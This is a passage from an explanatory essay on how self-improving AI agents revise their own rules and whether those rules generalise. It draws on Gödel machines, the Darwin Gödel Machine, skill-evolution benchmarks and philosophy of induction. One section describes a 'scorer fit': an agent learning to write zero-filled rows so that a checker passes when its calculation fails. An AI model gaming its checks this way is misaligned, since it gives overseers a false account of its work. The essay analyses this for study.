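# How self-improving agents can test whether a learned rule generalises beyond the cases that produced it

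## Agents that rewrite their own rules

A self-improving agent is a computer program that carries out tasks and changes itself according to how those tasks went. Unlike an ordinary agent, which begins every task in the same state, it keeps something from past tasks that alters what it does next. Most current self-improving agents combine a large language model, which reads and writes text, with conventional software that turns the model's output into actions such as running code or editing files. The idea is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a full formal design in 2003. Working versions built on language models date mostly from 2023 onwards.

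Here, a *rule* is anything an agent stores that changes how it acts on later cases, such as a written instruction, a reusable skill, a piece of code or a learned policy. The rule's *source cases* are the past cases the agent used to write or select it. Its *scope* is the set of cases it covers by its own terms. The scope is nearly always larger than the set of source cases, because a rule that covered only past cases would be useless. It is often hard to tell whether a rule holds across that larger scope.

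### How the loop runs

A compact statement of the loop comes from Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, who compared several methods by which an agent revises a *skill*, meaning a procedure, checklist or piece of code that the agent loads before it starts a task. At round $t$ the agent holds a skill $s_t$ and works through some practice tasks with it. It records what happened, and the record yields feedback $F_t$, for example the logs of the runs that failed. An editor $E$ (in these experiments, another call to the same language model) reads the skill and the feedback and proposes a new version, $s'_t = E(s_t, F_t)$. The agent then tests the new version and keeps it or throws it away:

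$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s'_t & \text{if } s'_t \text{ passes the check} \\ s_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent acts again with $s_{t+1}$ loaded. Suppose it edits spreadsheets and fails a task because it wrote over the header row. The editor adds an instruction to look for a header before writing, and the agent tries some tasks with the new instruction. If the results pass the check, the agent looks for a header in every later spreadsheet.

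The current agent is the *incumbent*, and the agent with the proposed change is the *candidate*. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also uses these terms. The *acceptance rule* is the procedure for deciding whether the candidate replaces the incumbent.

The editor sees only the failures that happened to occur and writes edits to repair them. As Piao and colleagues point out, nothing in the update separates a procedure that will generalise from the incidental details of the tasks that prompted it. The acceptance rule has to make that distinction, and these rules differ considerably. Among the methods they compared, SkillOpt edits a single document, keeps an edit only if it passes a check on separate validation tasks, and keeps a record of rejected edits. SkillGen scores a candidate by the number of tasks it repairs minus the number it breaks. GEPA keeps a set of candidates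 that no rival beats in one respect without doing worse in another. Trace2Skill merges lessons from many attempts by removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, which checks the text of the lessons without any new runs.

### What an agent can rewrite

The simplest part of an agent to change is its text memory. In Reflexion, a 2023 system that Piao and colleagues place among the early ones of this kind, the agent writes a short reflection on why an attempt failed and reads it before the next attempt. The underlying language model does not change. Voyager, an agent that plays in an open game world, writes programs as it plays and saves them in a library of skills that it can call later.

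An agent can also edit the software around its model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own source code. The agent began with a tool that could only view or replace a whole file, then wrote one that can view chosen lines and replace chosen strings. Later it added a routine that makes several attempts at a task and uses a language model to pick the best. Most systems make such changes between tasks, but the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it is running.

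Some systems go further and change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) presented SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training material. Given a passage of facts, the model lists their implications and is then trained on that list, which changes its weights. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score serves as the reward for learning to write better training material. Accuracy on such questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model's edit to itself could in principle be arbitrary code, but SEAL lets the model choose only training data and training settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

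Finally, an agent can rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes changes into one editable program, so the part that proposes changes can also rewrite itself.

These media differ in how plainly they show a rule's scope. An instruction in words usually includes its scope, which anyone can read. When the rule is a change to the weights, the only way to learn where it applies is to watch what the model does.

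### From proofs to scores

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set a very strict standard for accepting a change: the machine must first prove that the change is useful. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose formulas that refer to themselves inspired it. The machine starts with a problem-solving program, which may be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. It also starts with axioms in a formal language. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, its rewards, and whatever its designers know about the environment. Its goal is a utility $u$, typically the reward it can expect from the present moment $t$ until the end of its life at $T$:

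$$u = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over how the environment responds, taken from a set that the axioms allow. The proof searcher works through pairs, each a replacement program with an attempted proof, until it reaches a proof of the statement

$$u(\text{switch to the new program}) > u(\text{keep the present one}).$$

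The machine runs the new program, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher, only after finding this proof. Keeping the present program means continuing the search, so the expected utility of keeping it already includes any better rewrites the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore claims that an accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method, rather than just a small local improvement. The proof doesn't require calculating the exact utilities. For instance, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more time than installing the faster version takes.

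An agent with such a proof would have little reason to worry about generalisation. The quantity $u$ concerns the machine's whole remaining life, so a rule that suited only its past would fail the test, provided the axioms describe the environment correctly. Both the axioms and the proof are hard to get. Even in principle, as Schmidhuber himself noted, the machine has to pass over improvements it cannot prove, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. With finite time and memory, it has to pass over more.

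In practice, proving that a change will help an agent is hard well before Gödel's theorem becomes an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the underlying model's training and on the setting, and a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. It is hard to see what axioms could settle the question. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that formal proofs can handle chance, but that for a complex learning system both the proof and the model of the world it requires are hard to obtain. They replace the proof with a statistical certificate.

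The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to an agent by experiment instead of proving that they help. It keeps an archive of agents, starting with one, and picks a parent from it in each round. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a feature that it lacks, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on ten tasks from the benchmark, fifty more if it can still edit code, and up to two hundred if it is among the strongest. Testing is staged because evaluations are slow and scores are noisy; a single run of the whole system took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in eighty rounds, with the underlying language model unchanged.

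Its acceptance rule is looser than the simple formula for $s_{t+1}$. A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. High-scoring agents with few offspring are then the most likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, and a strict comparison with the incumbent would have ended that lineage.

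The design does not guarantee that a change will help in future. Instead, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding in general, and that better coding means better self-modification, since editing one's own code is a coding task. The first assumption is about generalisation, and Schmidhuber's machine would have had to prove a claim of that kind from its axioms.

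Zhang and colleagues observe in *Hyperagents* that, outside coding, an agent that gets better at a task such as writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own program. The original machine also relied on a handcrafted component, which it could not modify, to decide what to improve next. A hyperagent can rewrite that component. In runs on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, the agents built tools to track their scores and a memory for lessons about their own development. In one stored note on the paper task, the agent recorded that generation 55 had the best accuracy at 63% but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 reached 61% with a better balance, and that it should combine the two. About twenty minutes later, it recorded that generation 66 had fallen to 52% and was accepting 94% of papers.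 It attributed this to over-correction in generation 65 and wrote a new instruction to reject borderline papers by default.

Those notes are rules with causal explanations, but the evidence for them is thin. The full evaluation in that domain covers a hundred papers, so the gap between 63% and 61% would be two papers. The memory may well have helped the agent, but the agent had not tested this explanation separately from the scores it was based on, and a stored explanation can influence many later changes.

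In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agent could not change the evaluation or the method of picking parents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who work on a successor to these systems, argue that a fixed test limits improvement because the loop keeps only what scores higher. Once all the strong candidates score about the same, the scores can no longer guide the search. Their system lets the loop rewrite the evaluator as well, which raises the separate problem of how far to trust the rewritten evaluator.

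### Two rules about a summary file

Piao and colleagues recorded a small edit that shows the difficulty. SkillOpt was revising a skill for RBioBench, a benchmark in which the agent writes and runs programs on clinical or biological data and a checker compares the resulting files with reference outputs. The skill had told the agent to create summary files when required, but an edit in the ninth round told it to create one for every task. Success then rose on the practice tasks but fell on new ones.

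Take a stripped-down version. An agent produces data files, and it has two candidate rules:

- "create a summary file when one is required"
- "always create a summary file"

Both rules succeed on every past case that required a summary, because on those cases they prescribe the same action and so produce the same files. Any score computed from those cases will be equal for the two rules, as will any count of repairs and breakages, and adding more cases of the same sort would not break the tie. An agent that accepts a new rule only if it scores strictly higher will therefore keep whichever rule it wrote first, and one that also accepts ties will keep whichever it wrote last, regardless of which rule is better.

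An agent that follows the rule "always create a summary file" never misses a required summary, whereas an agent that creates one only when the task requires it can misjudge whether it does. If a superfluous file does no harm, the unconditional rule is the safer choice. If a superfluous file breaks something downstream, or takes effort that the task needed elsewhere, the unconditional rule does damage in every case that needs no summary. The two rules differ only in those cases, and a record made up entirely of cases that required a summary contains none of them.

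Both rules fit the agent's record perfectly, but one of them may fail the next time a task needs no summary. How could the agent find out which rule to keep?

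## What separates an invariant rule from a fitted one

Both summary-file rules fit the agent's record equally well, so any standard for judging one better must refer to cases outside the record. The usual idea is that a good rule keeps helping when conditions change. This is too vague to use because it doesn't specify what the rule must improve on or which changes it must keep helping under.

### A gain that stays positive

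An *environment* is a set of conditions under which an agent meets its cases. It includes the mix of tasks that arrive, the tools and data at hand, and the consequences of each action. An accounts department is one environment, and the same department after a change of software is another. Let $V_e(r)$ be the average value of the agent's work in environment $e$ when it holds the rule $r$, taken over the cases in the rule's scope. Let $V_e(\varnothing)$ be the average on the same cases when the agent acts without the rule. The gain is

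$$\Delta_e(r) = V_e(r) - V_e(\varnothing),$$

and the rule is *invariant* over a set $E$ of environments if

$$\Delta_e(r) > 0 \quad \text{for every } e \in E.$$

A *fitted* rule did well on its source cases for reasons that do not hold across its claimed scope.

The gain is an average within each environment, so an invariant rule can still fail in individual cases. But the definition does not allow averaging across environments. A rule that raises the score by ten points in nine environments and lowers it by thirty in the tenth has a mean gain of six points, but it is not invariant over the ten. The gain also depends on the agent. Telling a language model to use a calculator for sums helps if the model adds badly, but may only slow down its successor.

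A stricter definition would require the relation behind the rule to stay the same across environments. The rule "if a download fails, try again" relies on a relation between retrying and success. If a retry succeeds 60% of the time on one network and 20% on another, the relation differs, but the gain is positive on both as long as retries cost almost nothing. A rule can also fail even when the relation stays the same. If a retry succeeds 20% of the time on both networks, but the second charges half the value of the file for every attempt, the rule loses money on the second network.

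So a stable relation and a dependable gain can each occur without the other. Knowing the relation is still more useful to the agent. If it knows that a retry succeeds one time in five, it can work out whether to retry at a new price. If it knows only that retrying has been worthwhile so far, it has to find out again when the price changes.

### Invariant under which changes?

The definition requires a choice of the set $E$, and the philosopher James Woodward explained why. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) argues that a generalisation must keep holding as other things change if it is to explain something, and that this invariance is always relative to some changes and not others. An equation for the height of a plant, given its water and fertiliser, may hold for modest changes in either, but it will not hold if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1000°C. *Explanation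 and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) calls the range of changes over which a relation holds its *domain of invariance*.

Even an accidental generalisation holds under some changes. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes, which would remain true if Mars were in a different position or China had a different leader. If "invariant" means "holds under some changes", every true generalisation qualifies. If it means "holds under all changes", the plant equation fails, and so does nearly every rule an agent could use. Calling a rule invariant is therefore useful only if we specify the changes under which it holds.

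Woodward separates the coins from real dependence by asking about a special sort of change, an *intervention*. Suppose someone wants to know whether $X$ affects $Y$. An intervention on $X$ must meet four conditions:

- It changes $X$, and nothing else accounts for that change.
- The generalisation under test predicts that this change in $X$ will change $Y$.
- It affects $Y$, if at all, only through $X$.
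- It has no correlation with other causes of $Y$.

He illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so readings predict storms well. If a random number generator chose the reading and someone nailed the needle there, storms would come as before but the correlation would disappear. The rule about the coins fails in the same way, because putting a penny into the pocket does not turn it into a dime. The relation between the temperature and pressure of a gas survives, because heating a gas at constant volume does raise its pressure.

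Woodward calls a generalisation simply "invariant" if it survives at least some interventions on its own variables. That minimum separates the gas example from the barometer example, which is what a theory of explanation needs, but an agent needs to know whether its rule survives the particular changes it will meet. "Look for a header before writing" might be invariant across all spreadsheets from one client, whatever their size or date, and fail on files from a client who puts headers at the bottom. If $E$ is written down, someone can find a file that refutes the claim.

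Some rules are more invariant than others, but two rules can't always be ranked. One rule has a wider range than another if it holds in every environment where the other does, and in some where the other doesn't. Hitchcock and Woodward measure the depth of an explanation by the range over which its generalisation is invariant. If one rule holds when the client changes but not when the software does, and another does the reverse, neither range contains the other. Calling one of them "more general" then requires a judgement about which change matters more.

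### Four kinds of fitted rule

A rule can look good by luck. Suppose an agent that succeeds on half its tasks adds the instruction "begin by restating the goal", which has no effect. It still has about one chance in eighteen of succeeding on eight or more of the next ten tasks. If it does, and keeps the instruction for that reason, the instruction is a *chance fit*, a rule whose apparent gain was noise. The gain disappears on new cases, even those of exactly the same kind.

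An *over-broad rule* is correct for some cases but is worded to cover others where it is wrong. For example, "Always create a summary file" is over-broad if unnecessary files do harm. The rule still improves results on new tasks that require a summary. The remedy is to state it more narrowly.

A *proxy rule* relies on a feature that accompanied success without causing it. For example, an agent that answers questions from a company's files might learn to trust any document with "final" in its name. In the cases that produced the rule, one careful employee had both checked and named the documents. The employee's care corresponds to the air pressure in Woodward's example, and the file name to the barometer. The rule leads the agent to wrong answers in another department, where people write "final" on drafts they later revise.

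The remaining kind exploits the scoring. Suppose a checker compares the agent's data files with reference files, but looks only at the column names and the number of rows. The agent may then learn the rule "if the calculation fails, write the right number of rows and fill them with zeros". This is a *scorer fit*, a rule that satisfies the scoring procedure without doing the task better. Its effect on the score can be stable wherever that checker is used. $V_e$ in the definition therefore has to stand for the value of the work, not the score. The agent observes only the score, so it cannot detect a scorer fit by comparing scores, however many environments it tries.

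These kinds partly overlap. The rule about "final" is also over-broad, in the sense that it would be sound if it covered only the careful employee's documents. But an agent that does not know why the rule worked does not know which limit to add. If the source cases were also all contracts from a single year, a limit by year or document type would fit them just as well as a limit by author.

### Three hard cases

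Woodward warns against confusing invariance with breadth of scope, because a generalisation can be invariant even if it holds only within a limited domain or period. Suppose a quirk in one project's build script leaves old files behind, so a coding agent learns to clear the build cache before running the tests. That step wastes several minutes in other repositories, but the rule may still be invariant across everything that happens in this one, such as new branches, new contributors and new kinds of bug. Whether the rule is fitted depends on how the agent wrote it. "In this repository, clear the cache before testing" is accurate, but the rule is too broad if the agent leaves out "in this repository".

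Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that philosophers who praise stable causal generalisations treat two virtues, breadth and guidance, as one. The repository rule has hardly any breadth, but it gives guidance by stating when it applies, which many broader rules don't do. An agent deciding whether to apply a stored instruction needs that guidance more than breadth.

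A rule can be invariant even when it relies on a proxy. Suppose the company's software adds "final" to a file's name only after two people have checked the file, and nobody can add the word by hand. The agent's rule then brings a gain in every environment of $E$, so it is invariant over $E$ by the definition above. But the name does not make a document accurate, so the relation between name and accuracy would fail Woodward's test, just as the barometer does.

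A rule based on a proxy can work for prediction but fail when an agent acts on the proxy itself. A sailor can use a falling barometer to decide when to stay in harbour, but turning the needle won't prevent a storm. Similarly, an agent can safely rely on file names if it only reads them and the naming system stays in place. If it starts renaming files to make them reliable, the rule no longer applies. Other people can also break the proxy, for instance by putting "final" on drafts once they learn that the agent trusts the word.

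A proxy that has held in every case so far may also depend on a condition that has never varied. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of racism, which can create a connection between a person's genes and whether she learns to read. Without racism, the connection would disappear. Someone who had only seen racist societies could observe this connection everywhere and easily mistake it for a fact of biology.

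A rule can be true and still bring no benefit. Suppose an agent notes that the server rejects files over ten megabytes. That is true in every environment, but the agent's files never exceed one megabyte. The relation is stable but the gain is zero, so the rule is not invariant in the sense used here, and reading it takes a little time on each task. Such a rule can look useful if the agent only counts successes. Woodward discusses Wesley Salmon's example of Mr Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men don't become pregnant whether or not they take the pills. Similarly, twenty successes in twenty tasks with a rule are no evidence of a gain until the agent knows how it would have done without the rule.

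### The argument that the record cannot decide

Suppose now that the agent has stated its set $E$ and its baseline. A sceptic can still deny that its record gives it any way to separate an invariant rule from a fitted one:

1. The agent has only its record to go on.
2. Every rule that fits the record has a rival that agrees with it on every recorded case and differs from it elsewhere.
3. The record is equally probable whichever of the two is the better rule.
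4. So the record cannot separate them.

Bayes' rule makes the third step exact for the summary files. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that superfluous summary files are harmless, so that "always create a summary file" is safe everywhere. Let $H_2$ be the hypothesis that they break something downstream, so that only the conditional rule is invariant. The agent's data $D$ consist of twenty tasks that all required a summary, and it succeeded every time, so both rules have twenty successes out of twenty. If each success had probability $p$, it had that probability under $H_1$ and $H_2$ alike:

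$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p^{20}}{p^{20}} \cdot \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

If the agent began with odds of three to one that unnecessary files are harmless, its odds are the same at the end, and two thousand more tasks of the same kind wouldn't change them.

If the agent succeeds half the time without either rule, a useless rule had less than one chance in a million of succeeding all twenty times. The twenty successes are therefore strong evidence against a chance fit, at least if the agent did not pick the rule from a very large number of attempts. They are not evidence about whether the rule is too broad. A single score for how well supported a rule is would hide the difference between these two questions.

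David Hume made this argument in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He held that past experience gives certain information about "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time" it covered. The bread he had eaten before nourished him, but this does not prove that similar-looking bread will nourish him tomorrow. Logic cannot prove it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes, or that something falls from the clouds that resembles snow but tastes of salt. Experience cannot prove it either, because all arguments from experience assume that the future will resemble the past, and using one to prove that assumption is circular.

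An agent can easily fall into the same circular reasoning. It might conclude that a new rule will probably work because most rules it accepted earlier kept working. But that inference from past cases to a new one relies on the assumption it was meant to support. Hume also asked how a hundred instances could support a conclusion that one instance does not, if the hundred do not differ from the one. The same question applies to the twenty identical-looking summary tasks.

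The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word to show why the second premise is hard to deny. Something is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they make conflicting predictions about the first emerald examined after that date. *Goodman's Paradox* works through a formal system of inductive logic and concludes that the rival hypotheses receive the same probability, however detailed the evidence is. An agent can build such a rival for any rule it holds. For example, the rule "create a summary file when one is required" has the rival "create a summary file when one is required, until the end of this month, and never afterwards".

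Rivals also arise in less contrived cases. Woodward compares two systems of equations for the same four measured quantities. Both imply the same statistical relations, so no amount of passive data could favour either, but they differ on whether changing the third quantity would change the fourth. An agent faces the same problem when long plans go with successful runs in its logs. Planning may help, or easy tasks may both permit long plans and end well.

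David Wolpert turned the sceptical worry into a theorem about learning algorithms, usually called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. His 1996 paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compares any two algorithms by their expected error on cases outside the training data. Loosely speaking, each algorithm does better than the other on equally many possible targets.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two values, which makes eight possible bowls, and each kind of bowl is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six of the eight. The other two could be both tasty, both not, or one of each in either order, so four worlds remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts about the two bowls, it is right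 about both in one of these worlds, right about one in two of them, and wrong about both in the last. If all four worlds are equally probable, its expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{2}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same holds for every learner and every set of labels on the first six bowls. A learner who predicts that new bowls will resemble the old ones does no better than one who predicts the opposite.

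The theorem also covers acceptance rules. *Cross-validation* tests each candidate on cases held back from its construction and picks the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the two perform equally well unless someone makes an assumption about how the problems relate to the candidates, and he adds that nobody has formalised that assumption. By the same reasoning, an agent that kept only the edits that failed on its validation tasks would do as well, averaged over all conceivable worlds, as one that kept the edits that passed.

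### Replies to the argument

The first premise assumes that the agent only observes cases, but it can also run experiments. It can find a task that requires no summary, create a summary anyway, and see whether the task succeeds. Suppose the probability of success is 0.9 if superfluous files are harmless ($H_1$) and 0.3 if they are not ($H_2$). A failure then has probability 0.1 under $H_1$ and 0.7 under $H_2$, so it divides the odds in favour of $H_1$ by seven. A single failure would lower the agent's odds from three to one to three to seven, which two thousand of the usual cases could not do.

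This reply is the most useful, but it works only against rivals the agent has thought of and can test. The agent must first notice that all its tasks so far have required summaries, which is harder than running the test. If the scorer ignored the downstream damage, success would be equally probable under both hypotheses, and the test could not distinguish them. The agent also cannot test whether a rule changes at the end of the month until the month ends. And once the agent has added the new case to its record, the sceptic can build another rival that agrees with the enlarged record, so choosing cases can rule out particular rivals but never all of them.

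The agent may also have information beyond its own record. Its language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, and the documentation may describe what the downstream program does with unexpected files. In practice, these sources often contain the cases that the agent's record lacks, though the sceptic can fairly object that they are only a larger record, made up of other people's past cases.

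Nobody can refute the second premise, because the rival rules exist as a matter of logic. But an agent need not give them all the same weight. Equal likelihoods leave the prior odds unchanged, and those odds can favour one rule over another. If the agent has good reason to think that unneeded files are usually harmless, it may act on that reason even though its record contains no evidence either way. Such priors are often based on the length of a rule's description, with shorter rules receiving more weight.

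It is hard to say whether anything justifies the prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the no-free-lunch assumption, that any observations are equally possible at any point, misguided and absurd for real situations. It instead proposes an assumption from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, that a hypothesis that fits a large enough set of examples will also fit unseen ones. Most people reason this way, but the treatise acknowledges that the assumption is close to Hume's uniformity of nature, which Hume said nobody could prove. The assumption also can't settle which rule about summary files to choose, because both rules fit the examples but they can't both be best on tasks that need no summary.

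Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a more modest answer, which seems better. They observe that giving every possible world the same probability is itself a strong assumption. In the oatmeal example, it makes the two untried bowls as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, whatever the first six were like. The theorem therefore assumes a world in which learning is impossible, so its conclusion is unsurprising. They think it does show that no method can learn from data alone in every situation. A method such as cross-validation also takes a *model* as input, meaning the set of hypotheses under consideration. Learning theory can then show that the method does well relative to whichever model the user supplies, while anti-cross-validation has no such guarantee.

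For a self-improving agent, this justifies an acceptance test relative to a set of candidate rules. If the set contains only the conditional and unconditional summary rules, a few well-chosen tasks will probably separate them. If the set lacks the right rule, because the real danger is a summary file with the wrong name, the same test will find the better of two bad rules, and the guarantee will still hold. The agent gains a reason to prefer one acceptance method to another, but it must assume that its set of candidates is adequate.

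The last reply concerns the words the agent uses to state its rules. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. In his view, only predicates with that history are fit to project onto new cases. An agent built on a language model gets much of this entrenchment automatically, because it writes its rules in a vocabulary that people have long used for prediction and is unlikely to propose "grue" unless asked.

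*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment does not solve the riddle. One obvious difficulty is that a long history of use is itself a fact about the past, so taking it as a guide to the future assumes what Hume questioned. Grue-like rules are also sometimes reasonable. *Goodman's Paradox* considers imaginary cases in which it is reasonable to project "grue" and not "green", and holds that background knowledge decides between them. A real example from office work is the rule "Use the old tax form until 5 April and the new form afterwards". It changes at a date just as "grue" does, and an agent that rejected it for that reason would file the wrong form. Entrenchment also cannot decide between the two rules for the summary files, because both consist of equally ordinary words.

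An agent can record which priors, candidate sets and vocabularies led to rules that lasted, and perhaps it should, but this doesn't remove the problem. "Prefer rules of this sort" is itself a rule, learned from particular cases and applied beyond them, so it can be fitted like any other. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues more generally that a procedure for judging whether a way of framing a problem is adequate is itself a frame, and has the same difficulty one level up. The essay still allows that some frames are demonstrably better than others for some problems. Likewise, an agent can have good grounds for choosing one of the summary-file rules, provided it has met a task that needs no summary or has assumed something about such tasks.

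## How well self-written rules carry over to new cases of the same kind

An agent holding both summary-file rules could try each on tasks it has not seen, hoping that some of those tasks need no summary. This is the standard test in machine learning. The tester sets some cases aside, lets the agent learn from the rest, freezes its rules, and measures how well it does on the cases set aside. In 2026 several groups tested self-improving agents this way, and a good part of the improvement often failed to carry over.

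### Six methods under one test

Piao and colleagues compared five methods that revise a skill over at most twenty rounds (SkillGen, Trace2Skill, SkillOpt, GEPA and EvoSkill) with a sixth in which the model writes a skill once and never revises it. All six used the same language model, agent software and tasks. The baseline was an agent with no skill.

The study compared the methods on six benchmarks. SpreadsheetBench covers spreadsheet edits, SWE-bench Verified covers bug fixes, SciVisAgentBench covers scientific visualisations, and HealthBench covers questions from clinicians, which the agent answers with a literature search. The other two are the Clinical and Omics halves of RBioBench. The methods learned from training tasks and could use validation tasks to choose between versions of a skill. The test tasks were unavailable until every method had settled on its final skill. Most benchmarks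 had 40 training, 20 validation and 40 test tasks, but the two halves of RBioBench had 17 and 23 test tasks.

The meaning of "new tasks of the same kind" varied somewhat. The new spreadsheets could require the same operations as the old ones. On SWE-bench, the test tasks came from two software projects that had supplied no training tasks, and on HealthBench, from medical specialties the agent had not practised on.

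Let $a_q(s)$ be the agent's average score with skill $s$ on the set $q$, where $q$ is either the training or the test tasks, and let $s_\varnothing$ stand for no skill. The *training gain* and *test gain*, in percentage points, are

$$G_{\text{train}}(s) = 100\,[a_{\text{train}}(s) - a_{\text{train}}(s_\varnothing)], \qquad G_{\text{test}}(s) = 100\,[a_{\text{test}}(s) - a_{\text{test}}(s_\varnothing)],$$

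and *retention* is the difference between them:

$$\text{Retention}(s) = G_{\text{test}}(s) - G_{\text{train}}(s).$$

On spreadsheets, EvoSkill's final skill raised the training score from 42.5% to 60.0% and the test score from 27.5% to 30.0%. The training gain was 17.5 points and the test gain was 2.5, so retention was −15. With the skill, the agent scored 30 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks. Subtracting the baseline matters because 15 of those points were already there without any skill, since the test tasks were harder.

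Retention shows how far a training score overstates a skill, but it is a poor way to choose between skills, and test gain is a better one. A skill that does nothing has a retention of zero, which is higher than the −12.5 of SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill. Yet the spreadsheet skill's test score of 40% was the best of the six.

### How much of the gain survived

Six methods on six benchmarks give 36 results, and in 21 of them the skill improved on its training tasks. Of these 21, five kept the whole gain on the test tasks, thirteen kept part of it, and three kept none. Ten of the 36 test scores were lower than the score with no skill. The published scores give this breakdown:

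| Benchmark | Gained in training | Kept all | Kept part | Kept none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| RBioBench Clinical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RBioBench Omics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SciVisAgentBench | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The details make the five complete successes less impressive. On SciVisAgentBench the training gain was 0.4 points, so there was little gain to lose. The best retention in the study, +3.4, was for EvoSkill on RBioBench Clinical, where the agent solved one more training task out of 40 and one more test task out of 17 with the skill. The two halves of RBioBench shared a training run, so the same skill also produced the Omics result, which showed no gain. That skill is counted once among the five and once among the three.

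On HealthBench, the three skills with the smallest training gains kept all of their gains on new cases, while the three with the largest lost some. The differences are small, but we would expect this pattern if luck contributes to training scores, because larger gains are more likely to be partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new cases.

The individual figures are very uncertain. A success rate of 30% measured on 40 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, and retention combines four such rates. Comparing skills on the same tasks removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to reliably distinguish a retention of −5 from zero. The general shrinkage is better supported than any single figure, since 16 of the 21 gains shrank or disappeared.

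### Two edits and a judge

Piao and colleagues compare the edit that made summary files compulsory with an earlier edit from the same SkillOpt run. The earlier edit, from the second round, added instructions to verify that all required files exist and to check the numbers of rows and columns. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. The summary-file edit, from the ninth round, raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5.

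The second-round edit gained one training task and four test tasks, while the ninth-round edit gained two training tasks and lost two test tasks. An agent that ranked these edits by training gain would therefore prefer the ninth-round edit, which did worse on the test. However, a net loss of two tasks in forty could easily be luck. The pair illustrates how a training score can mislead, but doesn't show how often that happens.

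A careful reader might have been able to tell the two edits apart without running them. Piao and colleagues tested this by giving the text of each finished skill to another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded it on five qualities. The most heavily weighted quality was whether the skill describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes the details of particular tasks. In 108 of the 126 possible pairs of finished skills on the same benchmark, the skill with the better grade also had the higher test score.

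That figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because the pairs include the method that Piao and colleagues propose, which had the highest test score on every benchmark. If the judge always ranked that method first, that would account for 36 correct pairs, and the judge would have been right on 72 of the other 90, or 80%, which is still well above chance.

The judge did much worse on single edits. For each of 45 edits, it estimated how likely the edit was to repair a task and how likely it was to break one. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the actual change in test score on spreadsheets, and of about zero on RBioBench. It predicted that both of the edits above would do harm.

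The difference probably has several causes. Finished skills from different methods differ in many ways at once, and a skill full of fixed column names and unconditional orders looks bad regardless of what each line does. The effect of a single edit depends on facts outside its text, such as how many tasks need the behaviour it requires and whether the agent already does it. For example, advice to check row counts is useless to an agent that always checks them. The effect is also hard to predict because a single edit often changes the results of only one or two tasks, and some of that change is unpredictable noise.

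Piao and colleagues conclude that an agent should run an edit before keeping it. This is sensible, but the run needs enough tasks, because with a validation set of twenty, the success rate can only change in steps of five percentage points.

### Keeping a guide instead of a skill

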